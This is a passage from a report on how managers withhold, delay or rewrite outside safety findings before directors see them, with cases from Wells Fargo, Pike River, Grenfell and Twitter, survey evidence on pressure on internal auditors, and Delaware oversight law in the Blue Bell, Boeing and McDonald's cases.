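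The finding weakened further when a manager who had attended the engineers' briefing gave the team running the mission a spoken summary that left out the uncertainties. The team concluded that the foam did not threaten the flight. On 1 February, the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts.

These summaries went to NASA managers, not company directors, but the managers too had to decide from a contractor's evidence that others had condensed. The slide wasn't the main cause of the accident. It dealt with tiles, whereas the fatal hole was in the hard leading edge of the wing. The accident board also blamed schedule pressure and years of flights on which foam had struck shuttles without disaster. A clearer slide might still have strengthened the case for photographing the wing in orbit, which engineers had requested and managers had turned down.

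### What Wells Fargo's directors received

To meet sales goals, branch employees at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, sold customers products they did not need and opened accounts without their permission. The bank's independent directors published the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), for which a law firm conducted 100 interviews and searched 35 million documents. The report sets out, meeting by meeting, what managers knew and what directors received. However, the harm was financial, and most of the figures came from the bank's own investigators rather than outsiders.

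In August 2004, a manager in the bank's investigations unit wrote a paper warning that employees felt they could not meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they fell short. The manager recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals. The chief auditor was among those who received the paper. In December, a task force on the subject sent two senior executives a memo about its work that left out the manager's warning and recommendation. The investigation found no evidence that anyone escalated the paper further.

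Directors on the audit committee received some information about sales misconduct over the following years. One of their quarterly papers ran to 50–150 pages and usually mentioned sales allegations. Another reported suspicious activity under 21 headings and placed sales cases under "false statement". Management did not tell the board that sales practices were a noteworthy risk until February 2014, after the *Los Angeles Times* had written about them. The board had also received a 402-page review of risk management from McKinsey in 2013, which recommended managing sales risks comprehensively but did not describe what was going wrong.

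By late 2013, John Stumpf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, knew that the bank was dismissing about 1% of its branch-banking employees, roughly 1,000 people, each year for sales misconduct. He took this as good news because he thought it meant the other 99% were doing their jobs properly. He also chaired the board, so he had the figure long before the other directors. A committee of senior executives heard it in April 2014, and some of them were alarmed.

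The board's papers meanwhile became more reassuring. In February 2015, management lowered its rating of the risk from "High" to "Medium". In April, Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch business, told the board's risk committee that 93% of branches had "Acceptable" ratings for sales quality. Its members found the presentation superficial. The following month, the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank, and the committee asked for a fuller account.

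Stumpf told the staff preparing the document to include the number and percentage of employees dismissed. A revised draft reported that the branch business had dismissed about 1% of its employees for sales misconduct in 2013 and 2014. Then a lawyer questioned the basis for the figure, and somebody removed it during a conference call. None of the participants the investigators interviewed could remember why. From emails, the investigators thought it most likely that Claudia Russ Anderson, the branch business's senior risk officer, had argued, with Tolstedt's support, that the figure was unreliable. The head of the investigations unit had defended the figure and supplied exact totals.

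| Date | Dismissals reported to directors | Fuller figures |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | 230, from one investigation | 1,229 in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014, including resignations |
| May 2016 | 1,327 in 2014 and 960 in 2015 | The audit committee now had accurate annual figures |
| September 2016 | About 5,300 from January 2011 to March 2016 | Directors learned this total from a settlement with regulators |

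The figure of 230 dismissals was accurate, but it covered only an investigation that had begun in Southern California and looked for particular kinds of cheating. The investigation treated employees as suspects only if they had changed customers' phone numbers at least 50 times in three months. The dismissal totals for the two years were 11 times as high. Directors left the meeting believing that the bank had dismissed 200–300 people, mostly in Southern California. They received the annual figures a year later and the five-year total after 16 months.

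The missing figures may have affected at least one decision. In February 2016, a board committee set Tolstedt's pay for the previous year while its members still thought the number was about 230. Several directors objected to treating her like the other senior executives, but they gave way when Stumpf insisted. They might have held out if they had known the true figure was over 1,000 a year.

The deleted 1% might have alarmed them less than the totals, though. Stumpf had found the same percentage reassuring, and Russ Anderson later made a similar argument to American Banker (*OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*), pointing out that 5,300 dismissals over five years came to less than one per branch per year. Dismissals are also an imperfect measure of misconduct, since a bank that looks less hard for it will dismiss fewer people. Wells Fargo paused some of its monitoring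 for several months in 2013 and 2014.

The directors who published the Wells Fargo report had reason to blame management. An adviser to shareholders had just recommended voting against 12 of the bank's 15 directors (Fox Business, *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*). *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) notes that those 12 included all four directors who supervised the investigation, and calls the result an "in-house" analysis. Bloxham (2017) objected in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that the report largely ignored the board's own part in the scandal.

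The directors admitted some failings, including that they should have insisted on more detailed plans from management. They did not explain why they took so long to get a figure they had expressly requested. They had noticed that Tolstedt's presentations were too optimistic, but they could not tell from this how many dismissals were missing.

### The regulator's decisions and their reversal

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, brought cases against 11 former Wells Fargo executives. By January 2025, eight had settled, with combined penalties of about $43 million (OCC, 2025). That month, the acting comptroller, Michael Hsu, ruled against the other three.

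In the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), Hsu fined Russ Anderson $10 million and banned her from banking. He found that she had told OCC examiners in May 2015 about 190 dismissals, although she knew that the bank dismissed 1,000 or more people a year. He also found that she had softened a memo from the bank's internal auditors by changing "repeat sales offenders" to "second time training notifications" and deleting their text on the root cause.

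Hsu gave particular weight to an email about slides for the executives' meeting in April 2014. A colleague wanted the slides to cover what was not working. Russ Anderson replied that she would rather do that "verbally because this deck is subject to the regulators review". According to Hsu, Russ Anderson then told the meeting that the controls were adequate and did not mention the problems. She testified that she had worried about presenting information that nobody had time to check. She also argued that the examiners already knew the dismissal figures and the chief risk officer already knew about the misconduct.

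The OCC's separate *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) concerned David Julian, the former chief auditor, and Paul McLinko, who had directed audits of the branch business. Hsu found that both had failed to plan audits that would detect the misconduct and to escalate what they knew, and he imposed penalties of $7 million and $1.5 million. The directors' investigation had already reported that in December 2013 the auditors rated the bank's system for detecting sales misconduct "Effective", because it found violations and the bank dismissed those responsible. They did not examine why so many employees were cheating. The rating covered only procedures, but a director could easily have read it as reassurance about the whole problem.

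Little of this remained after the appeals. In April 2025, the OCC (2025) settled with Julian for $100,000 and with McLinko for $50,000. In October, the OCC's *Consent Order* (2025) set aside the decision, penalty and ban against Russ Anderson. She admitted nothing, and the order states that it does not decide the merits of the case. It requires her to obey banking law and show the order to any bank that employs her.

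Russ Anderson told American Banker that a settlement for nothing "tells you everything you need to know". The retired judge who heard the case speculated that the OCC did not expect appeal courts to support it. An OCC spokesperson told Banking Dive that all its cases were "warranted and fully supported". Tolstedt, by contrast, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination.

Hsu's findings about Russ Anderson are therefore disputed, and no court has ruled on them. The gap between 230 and the full totals does not depend on his decision, because the directors had published both figures eight years earlier. Their explanation of how the 1% disappeared is less certain, since it relies on emails about a call that nobody interviewed could remember.

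## How reports are withheld, delayed or rewritten

At Wells Fargo, investigators could not establish for certain who had removed a figure from a board paper. The public inquiries into a New Zealand coal mine explosion and a London tower block fire had better evidence, because they could compel witnesses to testify and could compare outside experts' original reports with what directors received.

### Pike River: a survey that directors never read

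On 19 November 2010, methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine on New Zealand's South Island. Twenty-nine men died and two escaped. The Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy (2012) investigated the causes and examined the conduct of the company's directors as well as its managers.

By 2010 Pike River Coal was short of money and its mine was years behind schedule. The company was about to start hydro mining, in which workers cut coal with a high-pressure jet of water. This releases large amounts of methane, which can explode when it makes up 5–15% of the air. If the roof collapses where coal has been removed, it can also push gas into the tunnels where people work. Engineers call this a windblast if the air moves fast enough to knock people over.

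That July, Pike River received a survey of the mine that its insurers had commissioned from Hawcroft Consulting International, which inspects more than 150 mining and processing sites a year for insurers. Hawcroft's assessors rated a methane explosion as "possible". They found that the company had not yet carried out risk assessments for windblast, gas ventilation and hydro mining. They also repeated the previous year's advice to assess the risks of the whole operation.

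Jerry Wallace of Hawcroft, the assessors, followed this up on 23 August in an email to Peter Whittall, a senior manager who became chief executive that October. The Royal Commission's chapter *Hydro mining* recounts that Wallace had seen a list of 15 top-priority actions the mine had yet to complete, and was worried that so many risk assessments were missing a month before hydro mining was due to start. The company completed two of them within ten days.

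One of these assessments covered the risk of an explosive gas mixture in the tunnel that carried used air out of the mine. Staff first rated the risk high, then lowered the rating to medium because of extra safety measures. But some of those measures did not exist. For example, the doors for diluting methane never came into operation. The commissioners thought the rating should have been "high" or "unacceptable".

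The directors knew that Hawcroft had surveyed the mine, but the chairman, John Dow, told the commission that he had not read the report and that nobody had briefed the board on it. He did not think it would normally go to directors. Their monthly papers gave injury rates and the time lost through accidents, which revealed little about the risk of an explosion. Dow also chaired a two-member board committee on health, safety and the environment, which was supposed to meet every six months but had not met for 13 months. The committee had recommended outside audits of the safety systems, but did not insist when senior managers wanted to wait until the systems were established.

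Four days before the explosion, directors questioned the mine's general manager, Douglas White, about safety systems at his first board meeting. According to the Royal Commission's report, he told them that gas was "more a nuisance and daily operational consideration than a significant problem". Methane had risen above 5% of the air six times in one five-day period the month before. The directors did not have those readings or Hawcroft's survey to check his assurance against.

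The finding was withheld in the sense that directors did not receive it, but in its chapter on the board, the Royal Commission does not accuse any manager of hiding it. Managers kept the survey because everyone, including the chairman, thought it belonged to management. In the economists' models, directors who know about a report become suspicious if nobody shows it to them, but Dow knew about this survey and took the silence as good news.

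Dow had treated an earlier warning the same way. In August 2009, a professional colleague told him of concerns about training and culture at the mine. Dow discussed them with David Stewart, an experienced mining consultant, and referred him to Whittall. Stewart visited the mine eight times between February and April 2010 and found serious problems with safety-critical systems. Dow later asked him in conversation how the work had gone, but did not ask for his reports. "He was engaged by them, the reports went to them," Dow told the commission. Stewart had not expected the reports to go to Dow. The company's health and safety manager did not see them either.

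Dow blamed the managers. In evidence that International Coal News reported, he wondered why those responsible "did not consider them to be sufficiently serious to tell me". He said they had had plenty of opportunities to do so, including at company dinners and barbecues. The company had used 36 consultants, and no director could have read everything they wrote, but an insurer's survey of the entire mine would have been among the first few reports to read. The Royal Commission concluded that Dow had assumed things were under control "unless told otherwise", and that this fell short of a director's responsibilities.

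The survey could have affected a decision the board made in July 2010, when the directors approved a bonus of NZ$13,000 for each staff member if hydro mining reached a production target by 3 September. The amount fell every week after that. The board did not consider how the bonus might affect safety. Hydro mining started on 19 September, two weeks before the company began commissioning the main fan that was supposed to clear the gas. Directors who had read the survey could have made the bonus depend on completing the missing risk assessments. It is uncertain whether this would have saved the miners, partly because nobody has established what ignited the gas.

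### Grenfell: seven years of missing warnings

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower in west London killed 72 people. The borough council owned the building, but a separate company, the Kensington and Chelsea Tenant Management Organisation (TMO), managed it along with the rest of the council's housing. Residents held eight of the 15 seats on the TMO's board. The council could appoint up to four directors, and the board chose three more. Robert Black was chief executive from May 2009, and the board had the power to dismiss him.

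The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) describes how Black and his staff handled a series of warnings from consultants and the London Fire Brigade, which enforces fire-safety law.

| Outside finding | What management then told directors |
|---|---|
| September 2009: consultants identify 19 breaches of fire-safety law | December 2009: a consultant has supplied a report on the fire-safety framework |
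| July 2013: a consultant lists 39 problems and at least 900 unfinished safety actions | September 2013: a review has taken place and an action plan will follow |
| March 2014: the fire brigade issues a notice about Grenfell Tower's smoke ventilation | May 2014: the chief executive's report omits the notice |
| October 2015: the brigade issues a notice about another block, Adair Tower | October 2015: after a fire there, the chief executive emails the board but omits the notice |
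| July 2016: the brigade mentions a possible prosecution over Adair Tower | July 2016: the chief executive's report omits it |

The first of these findings came from Salvus, a firm that the TMO hired after the fire brigade objected to the TMO's fire risk assessments and threatened formal enforcement. Janice Wray, the TMO's health and safety manager, mentioned Salvus's report in a paper to the board but left out the 19 breaches. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry called her "seriously at fault" for this and said Black was equally at fault, because he knew about the breaches and did not tell the directors.

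Four years later, the TMO asked Matt Hodgson, a health and safety specialist, to review its arrangements. His July 2013 report criticised the executives' leadership and warned that directors could face legal liability if some of the problems continued. When the board met on 5 September, Black mentioned the review but none of the criticisms. He told the inquiry that the report had still been a draft, which could have justified a short delay. But he also did not give the board the final version, which Hodgson finished on 13 September.

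The final version also replaced the number of unfinished actions with completion rates for high-priority work over about five months, such as 34% for each of two departments. These rates were poor, but readers could not tell from them that the TMO had 900 to 1,000 actions outstanding. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry could not explain the change. Two years later, 909 of the 1,850 actions on the TMO's list were still incomplete, and executives appear never to have told the board about the backlog.

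Keeping Hodgson's findings from the directors also made it easier for managers not to act on them. The inquiry thought that Black did little about either consultant's report partly because the board didn't know what the reports said and so put no pressure on him. A hazard that nobody fixes becomes harder to report, because the executive then has to explain the delay too.

At Adair Tower, directors eventually received some of the missing information. The fire brigade issued its notice on 12 October 2015, partly because the TMO had not done work that earlier fire risk assessments called for. Wray received it on 22 October but did not tell Black until the morning of 31 October, the day a fire broke out in the building. Black emailed the directors that evening and praised the firefighters' success but did not mention the notice. Five days later, he told a council committee that the fire doors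 had worked well.

On 4 December, Barbara Matthews, the finance director, told the board that the brigade intended to serve enforcement notices on Adair Tower and one other block. She did not mention the first notice either, although it had been issued 53 days earlier. The brigade had identified breaches at Adair Tower 19 days before the fire, but directors could easily have thought it was acting only because of the fire.

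The inquiry concluded that the TMO had a satisfactory system for reporting to its board, but that it failed because of Black's "entrenched reluctance" to use it for fire safety. Black could not explain most of the omissions. He denied deliberately withholding news of the possible prosecution, but the inquiry did not accept that he had simply overlooked it. The inquiry thought Wray probably had too much work for one person, and executives who knew little about fire safety relied on her heavily. Her workload may explain some of the delay, but it cannot explain why Black repeatedly left out notices he had already seen.

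Peter Apps, a journalist who covered the inquiry, wrote in *Board Member Briefing* that the board never had the chance to ask difficult questions about the reports, but he also asked why directors had not demanded to see them. The board papers had disclosed in both 2009 and 2013 that a consultant had reviewed the TMO's safety arrangements, so directors needed no inside information to request the full text.

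It is hard to say how far any of this contributed to the deaths at Grenfell Tower. The fire spread up the outside of the building through its new cladding, which these warnings did not cover. Some concerned door closers, which shut a flat's front door automatically and help keep smoke out of shared hallways. In November 2016 the brigade issued a notice about missing door closers at Grenfell itself and gave the TMO until 18 May 2017 to fix the problem. The fire came 27 days after that deadline. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 40* describes the notices for both buildings as very specific warnings.

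### Changing what a report says

Wray wrote two accounts of an earlier, smaller fire at Grenfell Tower in April 2010. In an email to the fire brigade, she wrote that smoke had leaked into the lobbies of eight floors and that some residents had called for help because they thought they were trapped. Her paper for the board six weeks later left out both facts and suggested that the smoke ventilation had largely worked. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry called the paper seriously misleading. The inquiry could show what had changed because the brigade had the email.

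A more elaborate rewriting followed the Adair Tower fire. Carl Stokes, an outside assessor, reviewed the building in November 2015 and gave high priority to fitting door closers wherever they were missing. Peter Maddison, the TMO's director of assets, objected in an email to colleagues because he believed that the law did not require closers on existing doors and that the TMO could not force leaseholders to fit them. He suggested reducing the priority to "low" or "advice". Matthews and Black supported him, and Matthews had Wray raise the matter with Stokes.

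Stokes replied the same day that the work should remain a high priority, but he agreed to call it "strong advice". Matthews told her colleagues that this wording carried no legal requirement or deadline. The revised document was intended for the fire brigade, which was considering enforcement. Stokes told the inquiry that he had felt able to change the wording because the work was already under way, but he accepted under questioning that the change appeared to result from the TMO's pressure. Two expert witnesses agreed that a competent assessor would not have given in.

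Maddison's objection had some basis, since an assessor can misread the law and a landlord may lack the power to do what an assessor recommends. The TMO could have kept the rating and added a note about the leaseholders, so that readers could see both opinions. Instead, the lower rating appeared under Stokes's name as if it were his independent judgement, so even a director who obtained the full report would have received the diluted finding.

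Stokes also had reasons to accommodate the TMO. It was his biggest client, and he had become the sole assessor for all 650 of its properties without competing for much of the work. The inquiry found that his willingness to argue with the fire brigade on the TMO's behalf had helped him get the job. Management can thus influence findings in advance by choosing an assessor who is likely to be sympathetic.

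### Twitter: allegations about a briefing and a consultant's report

Peiter Zatko was Twitter's head of security until the company dismissed him in January 2022. That August, the *Washington Post* and CNN reported on a whistleblower complaint in which he accused executives of misleading regulators and Twitter's directors about the company's security. He testified before a US Senate committee on 13 September, as CJR's *Peiter Zatko, the Twitter whistleblower, goes to Washington* (2022) recounts. His claims about the board are allegations, unlike the accounts of Pike River and Grenfell, which come from inquiries that heard evidence from the people involved.

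Zatko said that Jack Dorsey, then chief executive, had recruited him to speak frankly. According to GRC World Forums, Zatko claimed to have presented his findings to senior executives in February 2021, about a week before the board's first meeting of the year. He said many of the executives were stunned. Among other problems, he described how around half of Twitter's employees had access to sensitive live systems and user data, and how the failure of a few data centres at once could take the service offline for weeks or even permanently.

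The executives then told Zatko to brief the board orally and not to give it a detailed written account, according to the complaint as reported by KTVZ, a television station that carried CNN's story. The complaint also accuses them of ordering him to present selected and misleading data that made progress look better than it was. Zatko also alleged that they went behind his back to have an outside consulting firm's report "scrubbed". Only this last claim concerns an outside safety finding, because Zatko was a Twitter executive.

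Zatko made a separate accusation against Parag Agrawal, who had been chief technology officer before succeeding Dorsey in November 2021. In the complaint, published by The Stack as *Twitter whistleblower disclosure*, Zatko's lawyers wrote that Agrawal told him to give the board's risk committee documents that both men knew were false and misleading. They suggested that Agrawal was defensive because many of the security problems had arisen while he was in charge of technology. In January 2022, Twitter's chief compliance officer opened a fraud investigation based on Zatko's allegations. The company dismissed Zatko the same month.

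Twitter rejected the complaint, saying it had dismissed Zatko for poor performance and calling his account a false narrative that lacked important context. In the statement carried by KTVZ, it added that security and privacy "have long been company-wide priorities". It also told CNN (2022) that engineering and product staff could use the live systems only if they had a specific business reason, which addressed the claim about access but not the claim about what directors heard.

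Zatko had first-hand knowledge of the events, but he also had a reason to blame the people who had dismissed him. Some of his claims are easier to check than others. If someone altered the consultants' report, the firm should have an earlier version, and comparing the two would show whether the changes removed errors or warnings. The underlying data would show whether the figures were misleading. An email might record an instruction to brief the board orally, but the main evidence of what was said would be the minutes and the memories of those present.

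An oral briefing can be a good way to tell directors about a security problem, because they can ask questions and there is no written list of weaknesses for an attacker to obtain. But without a written account, directors cannot compare what an executive says about progress at the next meeting with what they heard the first time, and a director who missed the briefing has to rely on someone else's recollection.

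### How common the pressure is

No survey has measured how often managers change outside safety findings. The nearest evidence concerns internal auditors, employees who check a company's controls and report to both management and a board committee. Larry Rittenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Patricia Miller of Deloitte studied the pressure on these auditors for the research foundation of their professional body. They surveyed 494 heads of internal audit in North America, according to the Journal of Accountancy, and interviewed some of them.

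Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* reports that 54.7% of the internal auditors surveyed had been told to omit or modify an important finding at least once. It also reports that 49.0% had been told to stay away from a high-risk area, which prevents any findings there, and that 31.5% had been told to examine a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against somebody. The pressure included threats of dismissal or violence, as well as subtler measures such as cuts to the audit department's staff and budget.

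The survey supports the claim that most heads of audit have faced this pressure at least once, which could mean once in a long career. It does not show that managers interfere with most findings. Suppose each head of audit had dealt with 100 important findings, and managers had a 0.8% chance of trying to change each one, independently of the others. About 55% of the heads of audit would then have received such an instruction at least once.

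The figure also counts instructions whether or not auditors followed them, and some presumably refused. Some managers may have been asking for a genuine correction. Miller defined political pressure as leaders using their authority to manipulate audits for personal benefit or to protect the organisation, but a respondent who disagreed with a manager over the evidence might see manipulation in what the manager considered a correction. The figure could also be too low, because auditors who gave in may not want to admit it. Even if the 494 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The error could be larger if auditors with a grievance were more likely to take part.

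A separate global survey suggests how much reluctance to answer could matter. More than 14,500 audit professionals in 166 countries took part, and 23% said that someone had told them to suppress or significantly change a finding they believed was valid. Another 11% chose "prefer not to answer", CFO reports. Rittenberg, in *Ethics and Pressure*, added the two figures to get a "pressure score" of 34%, which treats everyone who declined to answer as having faced pressure. The lower result is consistent with the North American one, because the global survey included junior auditors, who are less likely to deal directly with senior executives, and asked about findings the auditor believed to be valid.

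Heads of audit most often named the chief executive as the source of pressure on them, at 38%, according to *Are internal auditors under pressure to suppress findings?*, a summary by the recruitment firm Barclay Simpson of research by the same foundation. Among other audit staff, 44% said the pressure came from their own department. A junior auditor's finding may therefore be weakened before the head of audit sees it, and again before it reaches the board.

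The problem could be better or worse with outside evaluators than with internal auditors. A manager cannot dismiss outside evaluators from a job or cut their department's budget, but can decline to hire them again, and a small firm may depend on one client as much as Stokes did. A consultant such as Stewart may also expect to deal only with the managers who hired him, whereas internal auditors usually have a recognised route to a board committee.

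### What a director could have asked for

Withholding a report leaves the most complete evidence, because the original still exists. Hawcroft, Salvus and the fire brigade all knew what they had told management, and none of them worked for it. Directors, however, see no report at all. Its absence may become important after an accident. Shareholders who sued the directors of Boeing and of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell pointed to what was missing from board records.

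| What happened | Evidence it left, or would leave | A useful request |
|---|---|---|
| Pike River's managers kept a survey to themselves | The full survey, and no discussion of it at board meetings | A list of all recent outside reviews, with the full text of the most serious |
| The TMO's executives reported enforcement late and left out the first notice | Dates on the notice, emails and messages to the board | Every notice from the fire brigade, with its date of issue |
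| The TMO persuaded an assessor to lower a rating | An earlier draft and the emails about it | The assessor's original rating and the reason for the change |
| Twitter executives allegedly had a written account replaced by an oral one | Minutes, memories and any emailed instruction | A written summary that the person giving the briefing has approved |

A list of outside reviews would have taken Pike River's board very little effort. Even with 36 consultants, two or three pages could have held each one's name, the date and subject of the review, and its most serious finding. Dow could then have left most of the reports to management and still have noticed that an insurer's assessor thought an explosion possible. Such a list would work less well if managers wrote the summaries. At the TMO, the entry for Salvus might have read much like the sentence Wray gave the board. Directors would need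 to read some of the original reports to check whether the summaries were fair.

Delay is harder to recognise from a single document. Black's use of the word "draft" in 2013 would have sounded reasonable to a director who heard it once, but less so at the next meeting if someone had asked whether the report was now final. Dates help because a manager has little room to interpret them. A table showing when the fire brigade issued each notice, when the TMO received it and when the board heard about it would have exposed the gap over Adair Tower, even to directors who knew nothing about fire doors.

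Rewriting is the hardest to detect from the finished report, because a well-edited report reads like the outsider's own opinion. A director can ask the evaluator whether any conclusion or rating changed after the company saw a draft. Some changes will have good explanations, such as corrections of fact or, at AI companies, the removal of dangerous details under a redaction right. Stokes might not have volunteered that his client had pressed him, but on the day he changed the rating he wrote in an email that the work should have high priority. A director who asked for that email could have compared it with the changed rating.

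Asking management for information can fail too. Wells Fargo's directors asked how many employees had been dismissed and received a figure that was accurate but far too narrow. A precise question makes such an answer harder to give. On the morning of the Adair Tower fire, Black learned that the fire brigade had issued a notice about the building. A director replying to Black's email that evening could have asked whether the brigade had issued any notice about the building in the past year.

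## What the law expects when bad news does not reach the board

Directors who receive a reassuring summary can ask for the original report, but the law rarely punishes them if they don't. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main companies are both incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. That law lets directors trust their managers if they do so in good faith and have genuinely tried to hear about the company's most important risks.

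### The right to rely on management

Delaware directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of care and loyalty, but courts generally defer to their business decisions, as the State of Delaware explains in *The Delaware Way*. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees and board committees. The same protection applies when they rely on an outside expert, if the expert was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence. Uebler (2010) notes that directors often have to rely on lawyers, bankers and other experts, for example to value a company.

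In the invented case, the directors approved a release after reading one row of a risk table. Section 141(e) would probably protect them, because the row came from the company's own staff and nothing in it looked wrong. But a director who had heard elsewhere that the evaluator advised waiting could not rely on the row in good faith. Section 141(e) does not protect the executive who left out the advice, because it covers only directors.

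### The duty to have a reporting system

In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's specialist business court, described directors' duty to set up a reporting system when it approved a settlement at Caremark International, a health-care company. Directors can breach this oversight duty by failing to set up any system for bringing central risks to the board, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it, including the warnings it produces. Lawyers call such warnings "red flags".

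In both cases, shareholders have to show that the directors acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

Shareholders usually sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. Directors normally decide whether their company sues anyone. To bypass them, shareholders must first show that too few directors could make that decision impartially, for example because most would probably be liable. Judges decide this before any trial and assume that the shareholders' detailed allegations are true. The accounts of Blue Bell and Boeing below therefore rest largely on allegations, though many come from the companies' own records.

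### Blue Bell: good reports reached the board

Blue Bell Creameries makes almost nothing except ice cream. In early 2015, its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection. Eight people fell ill, and three died. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court considered what the directors had known.

Inspectors had been finding problems for years. In July 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told Paul Kruse, the chief executive, that condensation was dripping into cartons waiting to be filled at the Texas factory. The FDA returned ten months later and cited ten violations, including another drip. Inspectors also found failures at the Alabama and Oklahoma factories between 2010 and 2014. Laboratory tests then began to detect listeria.

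| Period | What managers learned | What the board minutes record |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to January 2014 | Five positive listeria tests in 2013, then two positive reports from an outside laboratory on 20 and 24 January | 29 January 2014: nothing about listeria |
| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests, and three results for coliform bacteria far above legal limits | 29 April: a brief discussion of factory operations, and "a good report" from the state environmental regulator |
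| All of 2014 | Ten positive listeria tests | 30 September: an outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| 13–19 February 2015 | Texas health officials find listeria in Blue Bell samples, and a company test at the Texas factory is positive | 19 February: nothing about listeria |
| 23 February 2015 | The company begins a limited recall | 25 February: the first discussion of the problem |

The minutes for 2014 mention two outside findings, both favourable. Economists' models of disclosure predict this pattern, although the minutes don't show whether managers intended it. Even after the recall began, the directors left the response to management. In late March they passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and his staff.

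The Court of Chancery had dismissed the shareholder's claim. Blue Bell had safety manuals, outside auditors and government inspections, and its managers regularly told directors about operations. The lower court thought the shareholder was really complaining that this system had worked badly, which is not a breach of the oversight duty.

The Supreme Court disagreed because everything on that list operated below the board. Inspectors and laboratories sent their results to managers, who were not required to pass them on. No board committee dealt with food safety, and the directors set aside no regular time to discuss it. The court reasoned that managers at every company tell the board something about operations, so the oversight duty would be "a chimera" if that were enough. It considered food safety "mission critical" for a company with one product that people eat.

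The judges asked whether the directors had tried to create a better system, not whether one would have prevented the deaths. They let the case continue because the evidence suggested the directors had not tried.

### Boeing: the chief executive's assurances

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. Shareholders sued, and Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let their oversight claims against the directors continue (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, 2021).

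Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss the subject regularly. Its audit committee focused on financial risks. Groups of managers reviewed safety problems but had no established way to report to the board. Directors heard about safety when management chose to raise it, and most of what they heard was favourable or concerned business strategy.

After the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, assured directors that the aircraft was safe. The board first met to discuss the crash 25 days after it happened, on an optional telephone call. In February 2019, a month before the second crash, the directors put off any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished.

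The shareholders therefore had a claim under each branch of the duty of oversight, as The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) explains. Before the first crash, the board had no system for overseeing safety. The crash then gave the directors an obvious warning, which they allegedly ignored. Their reliance on Muilenburg's assurances was not enough to end the case.

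Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's executives. According to Fortune (2021), she said the board had failed to make "any good faith effort" to monitor safety. The directors therefore still faced a lawsuit over warnings that had never reached them.

Boeing's directors settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to the company. Boeing also agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety, to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair, and to have at least three directors with relevant expertise. Under new reporting rules, directors were meant to hear about serious safety incidents within 24 hours where practicable. These terms are the clearest evidence that an oversight claim can change what a board hears, although Boeing was also under pressure from regulators and prosecutors at the time.

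### Executives must report warnings upwards

In January 2023 the Court of Chancery confirmed that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. McDonald's shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, its head of human resources from 2015 to 2019, alleging that he ignored sexual harassment at the company and committed it himself. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster reasoned that directors depend for timely information on the officers who manage the company from day to day.

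Latham & Watkins' *Delaware Chancery Court Extends Oversight Duties to Non-Director Corporate Officers* explains that officers must report upwards any credible information that the company may be breaking the law. The duty mainly covers an officer's own area of responsibility. A head of AI safety would have to pass on an evaluator's warning that the company was violating a safety law, but a head of sales who saw the warning might not have to.

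A safety executive required to report "upwards" has arguably complied by telling only the chief executive. The directors then depend on the chief executive to tell them.

The duty is also hard for shareholders to enforce. Laster dismissed the McDonald's lawsuit that March (Simpson Thacher, 2023). The claim against the directors failed because they had responded to the warnings they received, according to Morris James' *Chancery Dismisses Oversight Claim Based on Board's Response to Red Flags*. Since the directors were unlikely to be liable, they could decide for themselves whether the company should sue Fairhurst.

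The better management hides a finding, the less likely the directors are to be liable, and the more likely it is that they, not the shareholders, will decide whether to sue the executive. Directors who have been misled may well want to sue, but they would have to admit publicly that they had been misled, and might prefer that the executive resign quietly.

Claims against executives have a better chance when someone other than the board controls the claims. After the drug maker Teligent went bankrupt, an administrator took over its legal claims and sued its former directors and officers for failing to oversee compliance with FDA rules, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*. Sidley (2026) reports that in September 2025 the court let some claims that two officers ignored red flags continue, based on their internal messages.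 The court dismissed similar claims against the directors but allowed the claim that they had no adequate reporting system.

Directors can still face claims when warnings do reach them. In January 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery let claims continue against some directors and officers of eXp World Holdings, a property company, who had allegedly failed to respond to clear signs of sexual misconduct (Akin, *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*, 2026).

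### When ignorance protects directors

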